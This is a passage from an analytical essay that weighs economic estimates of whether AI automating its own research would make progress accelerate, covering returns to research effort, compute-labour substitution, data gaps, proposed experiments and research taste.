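All three central estimates are above 1, and for language models the whole interval is. But the data on software progress consist of one average growth rate per field. Epoch AI had earlier used almost the same method and described it as a Bayesian update on a single data point. With one data point, it's impossible to tell whether Jones's equation fits, and the answer depends heavily on the prior.

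Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure effort inside a company. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they estimated, OpenAI's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 1.3 and 0.85. To combine them, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending, on the assumption that OpenAI divides its money efficiently. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. A more careful calculation gave about 75%, and they settled on 67%. They took algorithms to be improving threefold a year, which is 1.1 in logarithms, so

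$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This estimate of r is close enough to 1 that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress determines whether it falls above or below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which would make r about 0.8. It would be about 1.6 with the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks.

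All of these values assume that total research effort grows in step with software, as it does when E equals kA. But if compute accounts for two thirds of effort and the number of chips available for experiments stays fixed, adding AI researchers increases only the remaining third. The effective value of r then falls from 0.96 to about 0.32, and even the estimate for language models falls to about 0.6. Algorithms would have to improve more than 30-fold a year to bring the r calculated from OpenAI's figures back up to 1. These reductions assume that labour and compute combine according to a Cobb-Douglas function, and other assumptions would give different results.

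Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these figures with an estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who also used computer vision data and arrived at a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill's interval for the same field is much narrower, so the extra width presumably reflects Davidson and Houlden's judgment about how closely vision research resembles the research that AI would automate. Allowing for that seems wise, but it means that much of the range comes from judgment rather than measurement. Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50% in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

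### What a value of r implies

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central values were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of efficiency (A) would rise in proportion to A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

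The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates, with β set to 1 and the first doubling again taking 4.5 months.

| r | Source of the estimate | Each doubling takes | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | OpenAI's growth, experiment compute fixed | 60% longer than the last | Half as fast after 7 months |
| 0.83 | Chess | 13% longer | Half as fast after 3 years |
| 0.96 | OpenAI's growth | 3% longer | Half as fast after 13 years |
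| 1.26 | Vision papers | 16% shorter | Ten times as fast after 2 years |
| 1.39 | Average exponents of the three fields | 24% shorter | Ten times as fast after 17 months |
| 1.89 | Language model papers | 46% shorter | Ten times as fast after 9 months |

An r of 0.96 and an r of 1.04 would be almost impossible to tell apart for years. Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal in the long run, but the difference between 0.3 and 1.9 matters more for a forecast of the next two years.

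The 17-month figure also depends on the difference between the exponents, which the data barely constrain. This difference determines how quickly progress accelerates, while their ratio determines whether it accelerates at all. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill thought such values unrealistic and hoped that the ratio was more reliable than the individual exponents. With r held at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

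These calculations leave out the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, which would make everything happen sooner. They also assume that r stays constant while software improves about 360-fold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Which way the errors run

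Counts of papers and authors are poor measures of research effort, and the error could bias estimates of r in either direction. Only the growth of the count affects the estimate, so missing half the researchers does no harm if their numbers grew as fast as everyone else's. If a field filled up with people who publish but contribute little, effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher than the estimate. If unpublished work inside companies grew faster than the literature, the true r is lower.

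Ideas borrowed from other fields are a more specific problem. Modern language models depend on residual connections, which pass information past a layer of the network and owe a great deal to computer vision. OpenAI also uses academic research that doesn't appear in its own headcount or budget. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so counting them would lower the growth of effort and raise r. If effort grew at a rate of 1.0 instead of 1.15, the estimate of r from OpenAI's figures would be 1.1, just above the threshold. The correction may be smaller, since many academic ideas have never been shown to work in the largest models.

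The derivation also requires estimates of inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a finished model needs to do its work, because this determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can run. But the estimates for vision and language models use training efficiency, and those for reinforcement learning use the number of examples a program needs to learn from. Nobody knows whether returns are similar for all of these, so using the wrong one could bias r in either direction. Leaving out either training or inference efficiency makes r too low, because a company benefits from both. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the initial training, such as better tools for the model to use, which again makes them too low.

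The growth of compute probably makes r look too high. Software and computing power grew together over the period the estimates cover, and some software gains needed the extra compute. Josephson reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. According to Tadepalli, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 explains a gain of about 6,900-fold, of which all but a factor of 2.6 depends on scale. Counting only that factor would put software improvement at about 9% a year and r at around 0.1, which is too low because a company with a fixed but enormous number of chips could still discover new methods that work well at its present scale. It would lose only the further gains that old methods bring as runs get bigger. Nobody has separated these two effects well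 enough to say how much of the historical r would remain without compute growth.

Better software makes AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous, but the derivation treats a cleverer researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli points out that Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability are worth more than the derivation assumes, and r is too low. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly, which would lower r.

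Finally, economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Applying it to a workforce that multiplies a thousandfold in a few years means extrapolating far beyond those conditions. The equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, but some experiments can't start until others have finished. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, has proposed a version that limits how much research can usefully happen in parallel, in which a sudden surge in AI researchers helps much less. So the usual equation probably overstates how fast progress would accelerate, even if it gives the right r for the past. Trammell's version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

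These errors don't obviously cancel out. Borrowed ideas and neglected kinds of progress suggest that r is higher than the estimates, while the growth of compute and the limits on parallel work suggest a lower r or a slower acceleration. People can therefore find a respectable reason to adjust the estimates in whichever direction they already favor.

### Is r the right parameter?

Several papers from 2026 address a different question from the value of r. Tadepalli, for example, drops the assumption that AI already does all the research, and instead models research as many tasks, some share of which AI can do. Progress raises that share (capability) and gets more work out of each chip on the tasks AI can already do (efficiency). Research accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves,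 the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

There are therefore two returns, and each must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides an annual growth rate of 0.92 by research staff growth of 0.86 and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can do, with the distribution of working hours across tasks of different lengths to estimate what share of the work AI can do. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. After removing horizon growth that came from more compute, the returns to capability are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

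The 60% comes from the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people longer than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. Still, the returns to capability stay above 1 even with the least favourable of Tadepalli's fits, if the other inputs are unchanged. The returns to efficiency are much closer to 1. The rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17, and Tadepalli gave half the weight to the highest because it is the only one that measures inference. With equal weights, the returns to efficiency would be 0.92, below the threshold.

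When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges only span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. Progress accelerated in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But the model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that progress would accelerate at all.

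Cunningham and colleagues also avoid assuming full automation. They ask whether the feedback is strong enough now. Their condition, with C for AI capabilities, is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. This term is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second term is the feedback through AI, calculated by multiplying the effect of better algorithms on AI by the effect of better AI on the speed of the search for algorithms. Under full automation, with research effort proportional to A, the two terms become 1 − β and λ, and the condition reduces to r > 1.

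To apply this today, they measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark scale that METR also used at Anthropic. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers implied a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research four times as productive, while 9% would make it 2.4 times as productive. They conclude that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

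Unlike the other calculations, this one has the advantage that companies could check its main input every few months. But the 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and such reports have been unreliable. The comparison also describes a single moment, and the loop could become stronger as AI takes over more tasks, or weaker if experiments run short of compute.

AI could also improve things other than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider research in several sectors at once. Better software can help to design better chips, which run more AI researchers, and the extra economic output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in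 other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. On this view, progress could accelerate even if r for software is below 1. Forethought likewise thinks that the chip design loop (about 65%) and the chip production loop (about 80%) are each more likely than the software loop to overcome diminishing returns on their own. These loops are also slower because factories take years to build, so a forecaster who expects acceleration through chips should usually expect it later.

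Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the form of Jones's equation, which implies infinite software quality at a definite date when r is above 1. Nobody expects that literally, and Ord shows that it is also mathematically unusual. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI repeatedly designs faster chips and runs on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This result requires the time each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero. If no round can take less than a month, speed ends up doubling every month, which is still extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

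In Chan and colleagues' calculation, training time becomes a problem quite early. Once progress is ten times as fast, software efficiency doubles every two weeks, yet a large training run can take three months or more. Companies would have to fit more than six doublings into each new model or make most of their improvements without training from scratch. They might manage the latter, because AI can improve a finished model with further training, but there is little evidence about how much improvement this allows.

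Ord also shows that measuring r over a limited period can't prove whether an explosion will follow, because returns could be high now and fall later, or the reverse. A measured value above 1 is still some evidence for acceleration, but the outcome also depends on how r changes and how short the generation time can get. Ord adds that AI would be dangerous enough if it only made research permanently ten times as fast, without an explosion.

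### Do the formal estimates mislead?

One might object that the mathematics makes guesses look more reliable than they are. The r of 1.26 comes from a count of papers, an average growth rate and an equation borrowed from another subject, even though it looks like a measurement. People will repeat "tenfold in 17 months" and forget the conditions. Tadepalli admits that the analysis is far more speculative than typical economics research. Someone who distrusts the equation could instead study the obstacles directly, for example by checking whether AI is getting better at learning from a few examples or on the job.

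People who refuse to estimate r still have opinions about it. Someone who says that AI will "obviously" run out of easy ideas is assuming a low r, and someone who says that a clever machine will obviously build a cleverer one is assuming a high r. Writing down the equation lets them find out what they disagree about. It can also show that an argument fails. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but by Jones's equation it doesn't when r is below 1.

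This defends the models well but their numbers less well. Tadepalli's finding about which input to measure is useful even to someone who ignores the 49%. The 17-month figure is harder to defend this way because it changes so much with λ, which the data hardly constrain. It is best treated as an illustration of what an r well above 1 would mean.

### What companies could publish

AI companies hold most of the data that would narrow estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues ask above all for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much AI contributes to the research, for example the share of technical advances it produces. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring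 companies to report such figures.

Better data on efficiency growth would help most. Tadepalli's preferred source relies on the prices of openly available models, observed over less than two years. A company could instead record how much compute its best models need each year to reach the same score on the same tasks. It should report training and inference separately, along with how much of each gain would remain in a smaller run. That would help with two of the worst problems, namely using the wrong kind of efficiency and confusing software progress with growth in compute.

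Spending data would replace Ho and Whitfill's guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research effort, but this alone wouldn't change much. For any compute share between 59% and 75%, their method gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99, or between 0.23 and 0.40 if experiment compute is held fixed. Better records of who did the research would probably matter more, especially if they covered the use of outside ideas.

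Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take and rated how far AI has automated each. According to Tadepalli, it published only the totals. With the full list, researchers could check whether AI with longer time horizons automates as much of the remaining work as Tadepalli assumes. Ord would also have companies publish generation times for both initial training and later reinforcement learning, which they must already know.

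Even complete records would only cover years when companies kept both hiring people and buying chips. An estimate of r from those years could be accurate for that period but wrong for a company whose AI workforce grows a thousandfold while its chips stay the same.

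## Can more research labour make up for limited compute?

If AI took over all the research at an AI company, the company might soon have a thousand times as many researchers but few extra chips for their experiments. Some people expect the new researchers to find ways around the shortage, while others expect them to spend most of their time waiting for results. Who is right depends on how easily research labour can replace experiment compute, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, σ.

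### The ceiling that fixed compute sets

In the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa uses, more labour always helps, even if compute never grows. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is more general:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

F is the speed of research, K is experiment compute and L is labour, all as multiples of their present levels. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters today. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is positive, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for any shortage of the other. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits the speed of research.

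When ρ is negative, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so if compute stays at its present level, the speed of research can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −1, this limit is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so infinitely many researchers would only double the pace. The table gives the speed-up for several values of ρ, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
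|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | about 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no ceiling |

Small differences in ρ greatly change the values in the last column. Lowering ρ from −0.15 to −0.2 cuts the ceiling by two thirds, and raising it from −0.15 to 0 removes the ceiling. The weights matter about as much. If compute has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, the ceiling at ρ = −0.15 is 15 instead of 100.

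But a company may never get near the ceiling. At −0.15, even a millionfold increase in labour would make research only 46 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's median for ρ is −0.15, with a plausible range that includes 0. Kwa replies in METR's note that using 0 instead makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years that matter. If AI reaches 99% automation around 2034, the ratio hardly changes, because the supply of chips grows about as fast as labour. Kwa also doubts Lifland's objection to Cobb-Douglas. With infinite compute and a fixed staff, Kwa would expect superintelligence within weeks, and after that perhaps algorithms that would take humans billions of years to develop with today's compute.

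The table supports Kwa on the narrow choice between a ρ of −0.15 and a ρ of 0. With 100 times the labour, research is 6.8 times as fast at −0.15 and 10 times as fast at 0. But someone who thinks ρ is −1 would expect it to be only twice as fast. Kwa's reply also covers only the years before AI automates nearly all research. Kwa concedes that the choice matters most when automation is fastest, which is when people worry about an intelligence explosion.

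An explosion based on software alone depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, no value of r can sustain the acceleration, because research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress could still speed up a great deal on the way to a ceiling of 100 before eventually slowing down.

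### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu also made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected figures on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Nobody outside these companies can see how well their researchers manage with less compute, but outsiders can estimate what the companies buy. If a company chooses the cheapest way to get a given amount of research done, its purchases satisfy

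$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where H is the number of human staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff. At a σ of 1, the company doubles its compute per employee and divides its budget as before. At 0.5 it buys only 1.4 times as much, and at 2.58 it buys six times as much. The slope of the relationship between prices and purchases is therefore an estimate of σ.

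With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then try a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Their reasoning is that experiments have to grow as models do, because a test on a model the size of GPT-2 may reveal little about GPT-4. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

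An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, the largest training run becomes eight times as big, and the company buys eight times as much research compute per employee. If we count raw compute, the price halved and purchases per employee rose eightfold, so σ is 3 and the company appears to have bought more compute because it got cheaper. If we count near-frontier experiments, each one now takes eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much. The company still runs as many per employee as before, so σ is 0 and it appears to be paying the higher cost because it can't do without the experiments.

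The real data resemble this example. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
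| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Prices adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider all of these results qualitatively similar to the main ones. I don't think the 0.89 estimate is, because it is on the other side of the threshold and close enough to 1 to fit Cobb-Douglas. The estimates near zero are more consistent, but they aren't precise either. If we allow for errors in the data, the main one could be as high as about 0.7, which would put the ceiling near 6 with equal weights.

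The data are also rough, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. Companies may also have bought more compute because they discovered that bigger models worked better, which would raise compute per employee regardless of prices.

The worst problem is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so they effectively assumed that this number never changed. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides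 of the second equation. The regression actually measures how headcount moved with relative prices when training compute is held fixed.

Better figures have appeared since. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's reported $1 billion for research in 2024 was part of a cost spread over several years, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training. Epoch therefore combined the two, for a total of about $5 billion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of that total. They estimate that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public. By this measure, OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs, whereas the earlier figures implied it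 spent a third as much.

Using the wrong ratio does not affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, because the error changes only the constant in the equation. Nobody has published how the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024. If companies went from one experiment's worth of compute per final run to nine, the second estimate is meaningless.

In their paper, Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their versions. They say the first has better data, but that if it were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

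### Do useful experiments have to grow?

The two versions disagree about whether the smallest useful experiment grows along with the largest models, a factual question that doesn't involve prices. Showing that small experiments work doesn't settle it. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is always good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments, but each one still gets bigger as the frontier does. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed fraction leaves their estimate of σ unchanged. Labour can replace compute in this version only if researchers learn to work with smaller and smaller fractions.

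Better algorithms don't automatically help, because they save the same proportion of compute in the experiment and in the frontier run. A company could instead keep experimenting on models as capable as today's, which will need less compute to train as algorithms improve. But it would have to trust that the results also hold for more capable models.

Companies already do most of their testing well below full scale. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on everything except final runs, only nine times what the final runs cost, so it can't have tested every idea at full scale. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which examined the logs for a model called Moshi, found that 71% of the compute went to designing the architecture and tuning settings, and less than 4% to training the final models. These figures show that companies find small experiments useful, but they don't show whether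 companies can keep their experiments small.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how far results from small models carry over to larger ones by fitting trends to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking the predictions on models with up to 268 million. They traced most of the unreliability that earlier researchers had found in such small models to poor tuning. With 4 combinations of training settings per model size, no trend was visible. With 64 the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so even an extensive search takes little compute.

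They then used the method to work out where to place a type of layer in the transformer, a question that had taken the field years to settle, and found the placement that works better in larger models. This is good evidence that patient work on small models can replace some experiments that need a lot of compute. But small errors compound when researchers extrapolate, and Lourie and colleagues advise against relying on exact predictions. Their largest model was also about 650 times smaller than GPT-3. They studied changes to the model but not to its training data, and Epoch AI suspects that changes to data account for most software progress.

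Small experiments can make ideas look better or worse than they would at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look useless until models are big enough. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step probably wouldn't have worked, so a company that tested the idea only on models of that size would have dropped it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, reports uncertainty about how far many small experiments can replace a few large ones.

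The transformer is an intermediate case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found it 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Testing only at the smaller size would have badly underestimated the transformer, but adding the second test would have shown that its advantage was growing. Epoch AI extends that growth to 10^23 operations and gets an advantage of over 20,000 times, but warns that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Small experiments can therefore identify ideas that deserve a larger test, even when they can't replace the larger test.

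### Better researchers and cheaper questions

A company with abundant labour could also use its compute differently. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought AI might design better experiments, catch subtle bugs and analyse results faster. A company whose experiments often fail because of bugs could get more out of the same chips by checking its code more carefully.

There is now some direct evidence that more research labour can make up for limited compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same research problems, with one chip and 40 hours of computing time for each attempt. The participants only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempts to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

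In the CES function, this is better than having more researchers, because someone who needs 2.3 times less compute for the same result effectively multiplies K by 2.3, which raises the ceiling. Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as identical, so their estimates miss this effect. But the tasks in TasteVal fit on a single chip and give quick feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether the advantage persists when experiments have to be large.

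Checking whether a rewritten program runs faster takes little compute, but finding out whether a new architecture works at full scale takes a lot. AI researchers would presumably do much of the low-compute work first, and labour would look like a good substitute for compute while that work lasted. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such gains can run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only double its speed. After that, progress depends on research that needs a lot of compute, so σ could start above 1 and fall below it.

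σ could also rise. Companies have had more compute nearly every year, so they have had little reason to look for methods that don't need more. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that past algorithms work best at large scale because companies expected to keep scaling up. Researchers whose supply of chips had stopped growing might look for different algorithms, and data from the years of rapid growth wouldn't show how well those would work. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate is lower for the years since 2020 (1.49), but the difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that σ is falling.

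Without good data on AI, people sometimes borrow estimates from other industries. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing countries, cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States is 0.5 to 0.7. If the same range applied to compute and research labour, with equal weights on each, unlimited research labour would speed up research by at most 2 to 5 times.

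I doubt that these figures carry over. A factory worker usually can't produce more without a machine, but a researcher can think harder about which experiment to run. A ceiling of 2 would also mean that adding any number of researchers could at most double the pace of progress on the same chips. It's hard to believe that today's researchers choose their experiments that well, especially when an AI already needs less than half the compute on some tasks. This is an argument against a very low ceiling, but there could still be a higher one.

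Forecasters have to assume something in the meantime. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute is the only bottleneck, partly because it's plausible and partly because it simplifies the model. They acknowledge that this rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so using their forecast as evidence against one would be circular.

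### Tests that could narrow the range

The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, but nobody seems to have published any results by late 2026. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues included such an experiment among the data they wanted from AI companies, and noted that it would be expensive. As cheaper alternatives, they suggested using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

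The survey would be easy to run, but doubling labour is too small a change to distinguish the possible values of ρ. With equal weights and fixed compute, it speeds up research by 33% if ρ is −1, by 40% if ρ is −0.15 and by 41% if ρ is 0. Even under Whitfill and Wu's estimate that labour and compute are strong substitutes, the speedup is only 47%. No manager could estimate the speedup that precisely. The answers would be more useful for estimating the weights, which also matter.

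A hundredfold increase in labour would separate the possibilities much better, with predicted speed-ups of 2, 6.8, 10 and 35. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but one could give teams of 1, 10 and 100 AI agents the same problem with several compute budgets. Jaffe and Sherburn's setup doesn't estimate σ as it stands, because every attempt had the same compute budget and a single researcher. It would need only modest changes, since it already fixes the compute and separates the choice of experiments from the coding.

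If the hundred agents did little better than ten, the cause could be a shortage of compute, but it could also be limits on parallel work, the subject of a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. To tell which, the experimenters would have to give the large team more compute as well. If the team then sped up a lot, compute was the bottleneck.

University researchers could run trials of this kind on small models and extend the work of Lourie and colleagues to somewhat larger ones. They can't check whether a finding holds at the frontier, because that takes a frontier training run. An AI company could check this more cheaply by adding predictions to runs it already plans. Before each large run, its researchers would record which changes they expected to help, and by how much, based on small experiments. Afterwards, they would compare these predictions with the results.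 To find ideas that work only in big models, they would also have to test at full scale a few changes that failed in small tests, which companies don't usually do.

Old company records might offer the quickest way to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. A company could list the experiments that led to real improvements over the past several years and the compute each one used. The near-frontier version is closer to the truth if those experiments grew in size as fast as the final runs, and the raw-compute version is closer if their size stayed about the same. The Moshi study shows that researchers can sort this kind of log by research purpose, and a company could publish the growth rates without revealing what the experiments were about.

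Spending data would help estimate the weights and the assumed ratio of research to training compute. Denain and Wu found that the best source so far is the filings companies make when they go public, and they hope for more from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. But such filings usually give totals, not the size of individual experiments.

Data on how companies divide their chips between running automated researchers and running experiments could eventually replace the comparison of wages and chip prices. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure alone is weak evidence about σ, because the AI also became much more useful over those months. A longer record that also tracked the price and quality of AI labour would show whether companies keep buying more of it as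 it gets cheaper or reach a point where they need the chips for experiments.

None of these tests would show what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and the frontier stops growing. Researchers would have to extrapolate from teams of a hundred agents, and the CES function holds σ constant however far the ratio of labour to compute moves. Even a trial that estimated ρ at −0.15 ± 0.1, which would be remarkably precise for this field, would leave the ceiling anywhere between 16 and about a million, assuming equal weights.

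## How quickly does AI research judgment improve?

Research taste includes choosing experiments that make the most of limited chips. In the AI Futures Model, it matters most after an Automated Coder arrives, because AI then writes all the code, and research is limited mainly by compute and the quality of decisions about how to use it.

### Two parameters for taste

The model measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from an average experiment. One parameter is the ratio between the taste of the best researcher at an AI company and that of the median one. Kokotajlo estimates this ratio at about 4, meaning that an average experiment chosen by the best researcher is worth about four chosen by the median one.

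The other parameter, the slope, is roughly how many standard deviations AI climbs on this scale in a year of progress at the recent pace, with the standard deviation measured among human researchers. Kokotajlo's slope is 3.0. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, or about three standard deviations above the median, AI would go from the median to the top in about a year at that pace.

This parameter affects the model's forecast of what follows full coding automation more than any other. When Lifland's value of 2.1 replaced Kokotajlo's 3.0, the forecast time between an Automated Coder and superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

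With a steep enough slope, better taste alone could make progress faster and faster, without more chips or more researchers. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Jones's equation for research progress gives a simple version of the condition. Suppose taste T multiplies research effort E, which stays fixed, and taste doubles m times whenever software efficiency A doubles once. Then

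$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{(TE)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} \propto A^{m\lambda-\beta}$$

and growth speeds up if m is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. If r is 1.39, the average for the three fields of AI that Ho and Whitfill studied, taste has to double at least 0.72 times for every doubling of software efficiency.

### Eight problems and 24 experts

Until this year, forecasters had no direct measurement of how quickly AI research judgment improves. Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research provided one with TasteVal, an evaluation in which AIs and human experts choose experiments for a separate AI to code and run. Its eight problems include selecting training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts.

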